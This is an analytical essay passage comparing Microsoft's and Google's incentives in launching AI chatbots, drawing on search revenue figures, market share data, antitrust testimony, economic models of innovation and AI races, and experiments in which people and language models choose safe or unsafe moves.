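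In that article, Nadella called the contest "asymmetric". He said profits from search were "incremental" for Microsoft, whereas Google had to "defend it all". The table illustrates his point with a hypothetical case in which a bad chatbot costs each company 1% of its existing search revenue. The 1% is not an estimate of what either company risked.

| Illustration: each company loses 1% of its search revenue | Google | Microsoft |
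|---|---|---|
| Search revenue in a year | $162.5 billion | $11 billion |
| Loss | $1.6 billion | $110 million |
| Loss as a share of the whole company's revenue | 0.57% | 0.06% |
| Points of market share needed to replace it | 0.8 | 0.06 |

Google's loss would be fifteen times as large as Microsoft's in dollars and ten times as large relative to the size of the company. Google's search revenue was $42.6 billion in the last quarter of 2022, and 1% of that was $426 million, nearly four times what Microsoft would lose in a year.

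A larger loss could be too big for Google to recover by gaining market share. If each company lost 10%, Microsoft could replace its $1.1 billion by winning a little over half a point of the market. Google would need to replace $16 billion, or eight points, but by StatCounter's measure it already had 93% of searches, so only seven points were left to win. It would have to earn more from each search or find the money elsewhere.

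The illustration favors Microsoft only if the chatbot damages only Bing's business. Microsoft had another $187 billion of revenue, most of it from companies buying software and cloud services. If the chatbot's behaviour had cost Microsoft 1% of that, it would have lost $1.9 billion, more than Google loses in the table. Nadella's account left out this risk. It may have been small, since a company is unlikely to change its email system because Bing's chatbot insulted a journalist, but Microsoft was selling the same OpenAI technology to those customers.

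### What an answer cost

"From now on, the [gross margin] of search is going to drop forever," Nadella told the Financial Times. He expected chatbots to raise the cost of answering a query, and said he would accept less income from search for the chance to take some of Google's. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search, but he called this "a couple year problem at worst" (Inquirer Business, 2023, *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem*).

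The same report gives Morgan Stanley's estimate that Google handled 3.3 trillion searches in 2022, at about a fifth of a cent each. Dividing Google's search revenue by that number gives an average income of roughly five cents a search. At Hennessy's ratio, a chatbot answer would cost two cents. These are rough averages that ignore what Google pays for default placement, but they show why the same technology could look like a threat to one company and an opportunity to the other:

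- If someone who already uses Google gets a chatbot answer instead of a list of links, Google's margin on that search falls from 4.8 cents to 3 cents.
- If someone switches from Google to Bing for a chatbot answer, and Bing earns as much per search as Google does, Microsoft gains 3 cents that it did not have before.

Hood made the second point on 7 February, when Weiss asked her about expenses. New users would bring "incremental gross margin dollars for us", she said, even though each answer cost more to produce. She did not mention that Microsoft would also pay more whenever an existing Bing user turned to the chatbot. At these prices, if all of Bing's existing searches became chatbot conversations, Microsoft would need three new searches for every five existing ones to break even. Whatever their other purposes, the waiting list and the limits on conversation length kept Microsoft well short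 of that.

The figures also help to explain why a concern for margins could make Google wait in 2021 and hurry in 2023. While nobody else offered a good chatbot, Google could keep the full 4.8 cents by doing nothing. Once a competitor had one, Google could lose all 4.8 cents if a user left, so it would do better to offer its own chatbot and keep 3 cents.

Hennessy's tenfold ratio was probably too high for many searches. Morgan Stanley projected that Google's expenses would rise by $6 billion by 2024 if a chatbot answered half its queries in 50 words. Spread over half of 2022's searches, that is an extra 0.36 cents each, so a chatbot answer would cost less than three times as much as an ordinary search. At ten times the cost, expenses would have risen by about $30 billion, or half of Alphabet's annual profit. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought $3 billion would be enough, partly because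 Google designs its own chips. A long conversation costs more than a 50-word answer, so the estimates may conflict less than they seem to.

Hennessy was too optimistic about how soon the cost difference would disappear. At Google's developer conference in 2026, the search executive Robby Stein reportedly said that AI search was still much more expensive to run because it splits a complicated question into several searches (gentic.news). Google had already released it widely despite the cost.

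### Fear of harm and fear for margins

A chatbot could cost Google money by giving false answers, because people might stop trusting the company. But even if its answers were good, people might stop clicking on ads, and each answer would cost more to produce. The loss of ad clicks is an example of what economists call the replacement effect, in which an incumbent gains less from a new product than an entrant does because the product displaces profits the incumbent already earns. Pichai talked to investors mostly about the risk to trust, while Nadella talked about lost ad clicks and higher costs.

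Hennessy spoke about both harm and cost at a conference on 13 February, a week after Google announced Bard. He gave harm as a reason for Google's hesitation, saying that a company should not release a system that says "wrong things" or "toxic things" (SiliconANGLE, *‘Salad shooter’*, 2023). Business Insider quotes him as saying that Google had not thought the technology was "really ready for a product yet". He discussed reducing cost with more specialized models, and did not give it as a reason for having waited. That supports the safety explanation, but he had other reasons to emphasize safety. Bard had just made a factual error in its own advertisement, and a chairman would much rather attribute a delay to concern for the public than to concern about margins.

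Paul Daugherty, chief technology officer of the consulting firm Accenture, had less at stake. He told Reuters that large search and social media companies had held back mainly because of accuracy and the cost of serving billions of users.

Google's choice of model for Bard is evidence that it worried about cost. It used a smaller version of LaMDA, which needed "significantly less computing power" and so could serve more people. A company worried only about the quality of the answers would have had little reason to do that. But neither the cost of answers nor lost advertising explains why Google had refused to share LaMDA with a few outside researchers. Google probably worried about both money and the quality of the answers, and until ChatGPT came out, it did not have to choose between them.

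### Nadella's changing audiences

Nadella was even bolder in interviews than on the calls. He told The Verge that Google was the "800-pound gorilla" of search and that he hoped it would come out and show it could dance. "And I want people to know that we made them dance," he added (reprinted in Fortune, 2023). In another launch interview, published by TechCentral, he said search was going through a "sea change" and that such opportunities came "very few times".

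Eight months later, Nadella testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that the company's unfair tactics had made it dominant and held Bing back, according to Naishadham (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google*. A commentary in Fortune (2023) hinted that he was exaggerating, but also noted that AI had won Bing little market share. By the end of the year, he was describing his challenge to Google as "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

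He may have changed his mind as the results came in, but each statement also suited its audience. In February, he needed users and investors to believe that Google was vulnerable. In court, the case against Google was stronger if its position was secure. His predictions are therefore weak evidence of what he privately expected when Microsoft launched the chatbot.

His claim that Google had more to defend is much stronger, because anyone could check it against the two companies' accounts. Ockenden's slides put a dollar value on a point of market share, and he had them ready on the day of the launch, so Microsoft must have made that estimate before it let the public use the chatbot. If Microsoft made a similar estimate of what the chatbot's misbehaviour might cost, it did not give investors the figure. The calls show that Microsoft had a motive to accept more risk than Google, but not that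 this motive decided the launch date or led anyone to overlook a known fault.

Pichai's promises are easier to test, because Google soon had to act on them. Fifteen days after he told investors that Google would be deliberate about adding AI to search, the company dropped Bard's waiting list and opened the chatbot to more than 180 countries and territories. That was a quick rollout, but Bard was still separate from search, so Pichai had kept his word about the product that billions of people trusted.

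### Warnings in the annual reports

Companies listed in the United States must also describe their main risks in an annual filing. Lawyers draft these passages partly to protect the company, since shareholders who were warned about a problem will find it harder to sue when it occurs. Companies rarely state how likely each risk is, and they repeat much of the wording from one year to the next.

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Microsoft gave shareholders a separate warning about AI. It said that algorithms might be flawed and training data biased, and that poor development or deployment by Microsoft or others could "cause harm to individuals or society". It also listed lawsuits, new regulation and damage to its brand as risks. The warning shows that Microsoft had considered the possibility of an embarrassing AI product, although it was general and did not mention a chatbot threatening people.

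In a passage about the risks of investing in new businesses, Alphabet's filing for 2022 warned that products using AI "require significant investment" and raise ethical, legal and technological challenges that could hurt its brands. An earlier version of that sentence listed the challenges but not the investment, which Alphabet had added by the time Google was preparing Bard. Elsewhere in the filing, Alphabet warned that people might lose confidence in its brands if it handled misinformation badly, and that competitors' technologies could reduce the use of its products.

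Microsoft launched first but had described the harm from AI in more detail than Google, so such warnings probably don't measure a company's tolerance for safety risks. A more likely reason for the difference is that Microsoft was already selling AI tools for other companies to build into their own products, and could be liable when those failed. The 2025 version of the warning in Microsoft's *Risk Factors* extends the heading from reputational harm to "reputational or competitive harm" and names OpenAI as one of the developers whose AI Microsoft uses.

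## What the launches did to market share and reputation

Bing's share of web search fell slightly in 2023, the year Microsoft added the chatbot, and began to rise only in 2024. MPGone's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026) gives these yearly averages of StatCounter's data for all devices, with 2026 running only to September:

| Year | Bing, world | Google, world | Bing, US | Google, US |
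|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.20% | 92.08% | 6.91% | 87.21% |
| 2023 | 2.98% | 92.36% | 6.64% | 88.57% |
| 2024 | 3.75% | 90.65% | 7.38% | 87.72% |
| 2025 | 4.03% | 89.92% | 7.98% | 86.10% |
| 2026 | 4.85% | 90.42% | 9.53% | 85.39% |

Bing's share of the search market has risen by almost two percentage points worldwide since 2023 and by almost three in the United States. Its US share is the highest since 2014, when it had 9.9% and no chatbot. Its worldwide share reached a record 5.29% in September 2026 and fell to 4.8% in October, according to Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026).

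The desktop figures are harder to interpret. Windows Central's *Mock Bing all you want* reported that Bing's worldwide desktop share rose from 8.58% in 2023 to 11.8% in 2025. The share stood at 15.03% in October 2026, but StatCounter's desktop series had jumped from 8.91% in August to 14.65% in September. That many people are unlikely to have switched to Bing in a month, and Searchlab warns against comparing months on either side of the jump. Bing's gain since 2023 is more than six points if measured to October 2026, but almost nothing if measured to August. The August figure is also below Bing's 9.92% share in October 2022, before the launch. Bing's US desktop share of 18.8% in October 2026 was also measured after the jump.

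Bing's share on US desktops rose 2.1 points between the launch and mid-2025, according to the research firm Comscore. Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft vice president, shared Comscore's and StatCounter's numbers that summer and wrote that Bing and Edge had gained share for a fourth consecutive year. If that is correct, they were already gaining share before the chatbot launched.

### Other reasons for the rise

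Part of the latest increase may come from a change in the devices people use. Almost all of Bing's users are on desktop computers, whose share of StatCounter's web traffic rose from 40% in 2025 to 46% in 2026. Even if Bing had only held its share on each kind of device, that shift would have raised its worldwide average from 4.03% to roughly 4.6%, which is most of the increase. (This assumes that searches moved between devices in the same way as other traffic.)

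StatCounter also misses any search that does not lead to a click on a site it tracks. Searchlab cites an estimate that 68% of US Google searches ended without a click in early 2026, up from 60% in 2024. Google now answers many questions at the top of its results page, and searches that end there don't count toward its measured share. Bing does the same, so it is unclear how much this distorts the comparison.

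Microsoft may also have benefited from Google's problems. Windows Central mentions antitrust cases that made Google offer alternatives on Android phones, and complaints that Google's search results had worsened. The chatbot may well have helped Bing, but the share figures do not separate its effect from these causes.

### Two billion dollars a point

The figures below show Microsoft's revenue from search advertising for years ending in June. The first three come from its filing for 2023 and the others from its *Annual Report 10-K* (2026). Microsoft slightly reclassified some revenue between the two filings, so the small change from 2023 to 2024 is approximate.

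| Year to June | Search advertising revenue |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $9.27 billion |
| 2022 | $11.59 billion |
| 2023 | $12.21 billion |
| 2024 | $12.31 billion |
| 2025 | $13.88 billion |
| 2026 | $15.18 billion |

The filings confirm the widely reported revenue increase of $1.6 billion in the year to June 2025. Revenue that year was about $1.7 billion higher than in the year of the launch, and Bing's worldwide share was one percentage point higher, according to StatCounter. That looks close to Microsoft's February 2023 prediction of $2 billion for each point of share gained.

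The match is partly a coincidence. Microsoft was predicting the value of a percentage point of advertising spending, while StatCounter measures traffic. Advertisers were also spending more on search overall, so Microsoft's revenue would probably have grown even if its share had not. Google's search revenue was $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That was 56% above its quarterly average for 2022. Microsoft's search revenue rose 31% in the four years to June 2026, which suggests that its revenue fell relative to Google's even as its share of traffic rose.

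Microsoft does better if one measures its search revenue without the money it passes on to websites that carry its ads. This revenue grew by about 21% in the 2025 financial year and 12% in 2026, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft search ad growth drops to 10% as Azure tops $100 billion* (2026). The combined growth is more than a third in two years, so Microsoft may have kept up with Google.

Neither measure shows an immediate benefit from the launch. Excluding those payments, search revenue grew 16% in July to September 2022, which Microsoft credited to higher search volume and Xandr, an advertising business it had bought. Microsoft (2023) reported 8% growth for April to June 2023, the first full quarter after the launch. Growth was also 16% in July to September 2025, which Microsoft attributed to both search volume and deals with other companies.

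Even if the chatbot had produced the whole $3.6 billion increase since 2022, that would be about 1% of Microsoft's revenue in 2026, before subtracting the cost of running it. Later comparisons will be harder because in October 2026 Microsoft began reporting search advertising together with LinkedIn's advertising and premium subscriptions, and it no longer publishes a growth rate for search alone (Rijo, 2026, *Microsoft's search and ad sales, now with LinkedIn, gain 10% to $6.6bn*).

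### Chatbots in the Google antitrust case

Nadella testified on 2 October 2023, eight months after the launch. Google argued that chatbots had increased competition in search, and its lawyer asked him how AI had affected Bing. He said it had not dramatically changed Bing's market share. Naishadham reported that he called even the downloads of Bing's app "interesting but not … something you write home about". In April he had told investors that the app's daily installations had quadrupled. Both statements could be true, since a fourfold increase from a low base may still be small.

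In the same testimony, Nadella called his optimism in February "exuberance" about perhaps raising Bing's share from 3% to 3.5%, according to The Decoder. He told the judge that AI might even strengthen Google's position. He had good reason to sound modest in court, but StatCounter's figures support him, since Bing's average yearly share did not pass 3.5% until 2024.

Chatbots had become much more important to the case by the time Judge Amit Mehta ruled on remedies on 2 September 2025. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying for default placement. But he banned exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini chatbot, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He found that chatbots had not replaced search engines, but that tens of millions of people used them to find information they would previously have looked up there. In his view,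 AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft.

The technology that had seemed to threaten Google helped it somewhat in the ruling. Mehta was more willing to leave Google intact because he expected AI companies to compete with it, and the main example was ChatGPT rather than Bing.

### What the delay cost Google

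Comparison with ChatGPT is also the better test of whether Google waited too long. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Gemini app, Bard's successor, passed 1 billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier. The gap is wider than these figures suggest, because monthly counts include people who use an app too rarely to be counted in most weeks.

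Microsoft launched first but has had much less success with chatbots than Google. The Bing chatbot, since renamed Copilot, accounted for 2.18% of the traffic that chatbots sent to websites in October 2026, compared with 51.58% for ChatGPT, according to StatCounter. These figures undercount chatbots whose users rarely click on links. Bing itself reached 1 billion monthly users in early 2026, PPC Land's *Microsoft search ads bounce back to 12%* reported, but that includes people who only use ordinary search. The usage figures support Siegler's argument in *Bing When You're Winning* that Google did eventually respond, as Nadella had hoped, but to ChatGPT rather than Bing.

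Google's delay does not seem to have cost it much search revenue so far. Pichai said in October 2026 that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. MarketingProfs' *The Big Seven Platforms That Rule Desktop Web Search* reports that Google still handled 74% of the US desktop searches that SparkToro, a market research company, counted across 41 sites in late 2025. Those sites included Amazon, YouTube and ChatGPT, so the comparison is broader than one with Bing alone.

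However, Bao (2026) reported in the Chinese article *谷歌云逼近微软Azure，但微软赢得“财报日大考”* that growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 17% to 12% in the third quarter of 2026, and that Alphabet's shares fell 10% after it announced the results. Google's chief business officer partly blamed the growth of AI Mode, a chatbot-style search that earns less from advertising than ordinary search. An analyst at BNP Paribas expected the results to revive concern that ChatGPT and other rivals were taking Google's users. Google's executives had reason to fear this loss of advertising income when they kept LaMDA private, and launching earlier might only have brought it forward.

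The more likely harm from waiting was that Google lost the lead in chatbots. Google had LaMDA in 2021, but by the time it released Bard, ChatGPT was already the chatbot most people knew. An earlier Google chatbot might have become the best known instead, or it might have put people off by making unsupported claims, as LaMDA had in Google's tests.

### Did Sydney or Bard leave lasting distrust?

There is little direct evidence that either chatbot did lasting damage to its maker's reputation. Researchers could measure this by surveying the same people about Microsoft or Google before and after the incidents, or by comparing people who had heard of the incidents with similar people who had not. General surveys about trust in AI cannot isolate this effect, because the answers also reflect ChatGPT, news about jobs and everything else people have heard about AI.

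Business customers provided most of Microsoft's revenue, and they don't appear to have been put off. By June 2026 they were paying for more than 30 million subscriptions to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for its office software, PPC Land reported. Microsoft's total revenue had grown by two-thirds since 2022. Some customers may have bought less than they would have otherwise, but any effect was too small to show in these figures.

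Google's immediate loss was more visible, as Alphabet's shares fell sharply in February 2023 after Bard made a mistake in an advertisement, although they recovered within a few months. Investors may have worried as much about Google falling behind Microsoft as about false answers. Gemini and ordinary search have both grown since then, which makes a widespread boycott of Google very unlikely. That growth does not rule out distrust, because people often use products they do not fully trust, and usage figures include people who double-check every answer.

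Microsoft and Google have since renamed their chatbots, which makes any lingering distrust harder to trace. Someone who avoided Bing Chat in 2023 may now use Copilot without connecting the two, and the same goes for Bard and Gemini. Usage figures also don't reflect harm to people from hostile or false answers, unless enough of those people left to change the total.

### Good results and good decisions

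Microsoft gained some share and avoided a disaster, but that does not prove it was right to launch when it did, because luck and other companies' choices also affect the result. A decision is sound if it was reasonable given what the company knew, or could easily have found out, at the time.

A good result is especially weak evidence when the danger is a rare disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful launch has a 1% chance of causing serious harm and a reckless one has a 10% chance. An observer who cannot tell which kind a launch was begins by considering them equally likely. If no serious harm follows, the probability that the launch was careful rises only to

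0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) = 52%.

Even reckless launches would have turned out well nine times out of ten. A bad result is more informative than a good one, because harm would raise the probability that the launch was reckless to 91%. But an observer who condemned the company could still be wrong, since it might have been careful and unlucky.

Judging the launch by its results also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Instead of launching on 7 February, Microsoft could have waited about five weeks for OpenAI to finish refining and testing GPT-4. The delay might have spared some users Sydney's threats. It would probably have made little difference to Bing's market share, which did not rise until the following year. Microsoft could not have known that in February 2023, but it did know that OpenAI had not yet released the model.

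When Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, it did not know how many people would forgive a chatbot for making things up, so ChatGPT's later success does not by itself show that the refusal was a mistake. By December 2022 Google had much better evidence that people would, which made its decision to keep waiting harder to defend.

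## What models and experiments say about position and risk

Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether a company that dominates a market is slower to adopt something new. In some of their models it waits and in others it rushes to be first, depending mostly on whether it expects someone else to act.

### Replacement and pre-emption

Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, found that an invention is worth less to a monopolist than to an outside inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. *Competition and Innovation* explains that the monopolist "will merely replace itself". The economist Jean Tirole named this the replacement effect.

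The table gives invented yearly profits for an incumbent and an entrant, a company that is not yet in the market.

| Who launches the new product | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| Only the incumbent | 120 | 0 |
| Only the entrant | 40 | 50 |

If the incumbent is sure that nobody else can launch, it gains 20 by launching. An outsider who could take over the whole market would gain 120. The difference of 100 is the profit the incumbent already had. This difference matters less when the new product is a bigger improvement. If the new product would earn 300, the incumbent would gain 200 and the outsider 300.

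Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped this assumption in 1982 and got the opposite result. In their model, the incumbent earns 120 if it launches first and 40 if the entrant does. Being first is therefore worth 80 to the incumbent but only 50 to the entrant, so the incumbent will outspend the entrant to be first. This holds whenever a monopolist would earn more than two competitors combined (here, 120 against 90). Even a monopolist that is bad at research may get the patent first.

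Salant (1982) objected in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that this works only if companies cannot sell their patents. If they can, the more efficient entrant wins the race, and the two companies then bargain over who ends up with the patent. In the example, the entrant could sell the patent for between 50 and 80, and both companies would be better off.

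Both models are about spending on research, whereas Google already had LaMDA and only had to decide whether to release it. Launching a chatbot also does not keep competitors out the way a patent does. If Google had released LaMDA in 2021, OpenAI could still have released ChatGPT. Nault and Vandenbosch (2000) are closer to Google's problem because they discuss when to launch. They cite their own earlier finding that an incumbent facing possible entrants should launch sooner than it otherwise would, even after accounting for the sales the new product takes from its older one. The incumbent may have to lose money at the margin to protect its lead.

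Arrow's conclusion is also less certain for new products than for cheaper ways of making old ones. In the model from *Product Innovation Incentives*, a monopolist that would sell both the old and the new product has more reason to innovate than a newcomer competing against the old one, but only if the new product is higher quality. In 2021, Google's tests left it unclear whether a chatbot was better than a page of links for looking up facts.

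Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, fitted a model to data on makers of hard disk drives from 1981 to 1998. Incumbents had lower costs than entrants and strong reasons to pre-empt them, but still moved later. Igami estimated that the replacement effect, the fear of losing sales of their existing drives, explained at least 51% of the gap in timing. This figure comes from a draft of a study published in 2017.

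None of these models includes the risk that a product might hurt people or embarrass its maker, but that risk is easy to add. Suppose a company launches whenever its gain is larger than the expected cost of the product's misbehaviour. With the profits in the table, an incumbent with no rival would accept an expected cost of up to 20, and the entrant up to 50. An incumbent that could keep the entrant out by launching first would accept up to 80. The incumbent could therefore go from the most cautious company to the least cautious with no change in its product or principles. A given fault may still harm the incumbent more, as Google's executives told their staff in 2022.

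### Why a company that is behind gambles

In Cabral and Anderson's *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, two players compete over time. Their choices affect how much the gap between them varies, but not which way it moves on average. A player earns more the further ahead it is, though its earnings have an upper and a lower limit. Patient players play it safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind.

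The limits on how much a company can gain or lose produce this result. Suppose a company level with its rival earns 50. A company three steps behind earns 10, and falling to six steps behind reduces that only to 5, because it has little left to lose. A company three steps ahead earns 90, and moving to six steps ahead raises that only to 95, because it already has nearly the whole market. Each company can stay where it is or take a gamble with equal chances of moving three steps forward or back.

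| Starting position | Stay put | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps behind | 10 | (5 + 50) / 2 = 27.5 |
| Three steps ahead | 90 | (50 + 95) / 2 = 72.5 |

The same gamble almost triples the laggard's expected earnings and cuts the leader's by a fifth.

Cabral (2000) showed in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* that a laggard may even accept a gamble that is worse on average. In the model, two companies choose between two lines of research. If they choose the same one, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. The leader therefore wants to copy the laggard, while the laggard wants to do something different and will sometimes pick the less promising line to do so. As a result, the leader pulls further ahead on average. Cabral compared the contest to a sailing race between two boats, in which the leader shadows the boat behind. With more boats the best strategy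 is much more complicated, and Cabral suspected that the same was true of research with more companies.

This resembles what happened in early 2023, when Microsoft tried something new in search and Google followed, although Google was also responding to OpenAI, so more than two companies were competing. In these models, "risk" means uncertainty about how well the company will do, which is narrower than its meaning in a debate about safety. It includes harm to users only if they leave, sue or complain enough to cost the company money, so a company that is behind could take a huge commercial risk on a harmless product.

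### Races towards a shared disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

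A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so it can expect at most *s* − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore be as safe as it likes up to the point where these are equal:

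*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = Δ / *e*.

With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the leader's AI is safe half the time. With a lead of 0.1 it is safe only 10% of the time, and the chance of safety falls to zero as the lead does. Any lead larger than *e* allows complete safety. In this model a close race is dangerous because the leader cannot take full precautions without risking its lead, even though the laggard would take fewer.

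Disaster is more likely when teams know about their competitors' capabilities. For two teams with *e* = 1 and capabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the chance of disaster at 50% if neither team knows its own capability or the other's, and at 67% if both capabilities are public.

Making victory less valuable reduces the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added to the model a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profits. If they all pledged half to causes they valued fully, the effective enmity would halve. A leader with a lead of 0.1 would then be safe 20% of the time instead of 10%.

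The leader in this model is the team with the best technology, which is not necessarily the company with the largest existing business. In the model, a disaster also hurts every team equally, but Sydney's outbursts embarrassed Microsoft much more than Google, which may even have benefited from them. A company whose failures hurt it but not its rivals has more reason to be careful than a team in the model does.

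Two papers from late 2026 also assume a shared disaster, but the companies in them choose how fast to develop AI. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced of two companies passes it. If the danger is low, both companies race in the only equilibrium of the type the paper mainly studies. If it is high, restraint is the only one of the paper's two main patterns that remains an equilibrium. At levels in between, either racing or restraint can occur.

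Under restraint, the leader pauses at some point while the follower races to catch up. The follower adds no danger by catching up, because only the leader's capability determines the danger. The difference in their behavior therefore doesn't come from the incumbent being cautious and the challenger reckless. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress for a while, because a company that breaks it can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals made a race more dangerous, so secrecy can help or hurt depending on whether companies have a chance to react.

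Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compared three competing labs with three labs under a common rule. In an illustrative scenario, the competing labs get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, while the labs under the rule take 69. Gan attributes most of the difference to the contest for commercial leadership. This result is partly built in, because Gan fitted the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to race at the assumed speed. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and safety improves much less than it would if the rule bound them all. Anthropic exercised this kind of unilateral restraint when it held back Claude in 2022.

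### Safe or Unsafe: an experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people recruited online race each other in pairs, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved a player one and a half steps and earned 1.4 points more than Safe, whatever the rival chose. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the players split the points if they tied.

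Unsafe moves carried a delayed cost. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings, with a probability of

maximum risk × share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe.

The maximum chance of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who had played Unsafe in six of nine rounds would face a 40% chance.

Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61.2 points each in the 10% group but only 6.8 in the 90% group. People in the 90% group still often chose Unsafe.

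Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Unsafe less at 90% than at 60%, and they expected people who liked risk more in a separate gambling task to play Unsafe more. The results supported neither prediction. The 60% and 90% groups played almost identically. A 10% group, which the researchers added later, played Unsafe somewhat more than the other two.

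They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). For a player who had just played Safe and had an average lead, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had played Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

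The evidence about position is weaker. The effect of being one step further ahead depends on what both players did in the previous round. It is the sum of the relevant coefficients in the fullest version of the analysis, and a negative sum means less Unsafe play.

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Effect of one more step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.296 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.078 |
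| Unsafe | Safe | +0.170 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.205 |

The paper's title is stronger than its results support. Being ahead significantly reduced Unsafe play only when both players had just played Safe, and that result was borderline (p = 0.048). It was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first move (−0.238, p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, being ahead was associated with more Unsafe play.

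The estimated influence of the rival's move also depends on the method. The preregistered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others throughout, gave a coefficient of only 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may reflect pairs in which both people liked to play Unsafe.

The rules also complicate any conclusion about how falling behind affects risk-taking. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so someone too far behind to catch up could play Unsafe without risking one. If players who were behind did take more risks, they may just have been responding to this rule. Unsafe moves also put players ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of a lead from the habit of playing Unsafe that may have produced it.

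No participant had an existing business to protect, so the experiment cannot show how an incumbent behaves. Every participant also had a rival, so it cannot show whether competition itself makes people less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their main findings are exploratory and do not establish what caused each choice. The experiment is still a useful source of hypotheses, the best supported of which is that people take more risks after seeing a competitor do so.

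### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to language models. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three Google Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people at 54%, but it responded much less than people did to its opponent's last move.

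The researchers also ran races with three to five players. With no special instructions, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it played Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect the pattern reversed because models that often play Unsafe tend to end up in front. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about 85% of the time without special instructions, whatever its position.

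The prompt mattered far more than position. Describing the executive as most daring instead of most cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Some models may also have been unable to follow the game. The researchers tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the larger models. The races show how these models respond to these prompts, but they are poor evidence about how executives decide to launch a product.

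### Three predictions

If Nadella was right about why Google hesitated, companies with less to lose should release products with worse known faults. Cabral and Anderson's model supports this, as long as harm to users also costs the company money. The experiment adds little because its results on position are fragile. A fair test would compare an incumbent and a challenger that knew of similar faults before launch. A challenger's product failing after launch isn't enough evidence, since the company may not have foreseen the failure. The prediction would be wrong if incumbents released products with such faults as readily as challengers did. Anthropic's delay counts against the prediction, but one exception isn't enough to rule out a general tendency.

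Leaders can also be expected to become less cautious once a rival launches. In the example with invented profits, the threat of an entrant raised the cost an incumbent would accept from 20 to 80. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader cuts precautions as its lead shrinks, and people in the experiment played Unsafe more after their rivals did. But an incumbent may launch after a rival for other reasons, for example because its product has improved or because the rival's launch showed that the public forgives mistakes. The best evidence would be a leader that treated a fault as a reason to wait, then accepted the same fault after a rival launched. The prediction would fail if leaders kept to their earlier standards and let the rival get ahead, or relaxed them just as quickly when nobody else had launched. Google's announcement of Bard ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch fits the prediction,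 but the idea came from that case, so it has to be tested on other launches.

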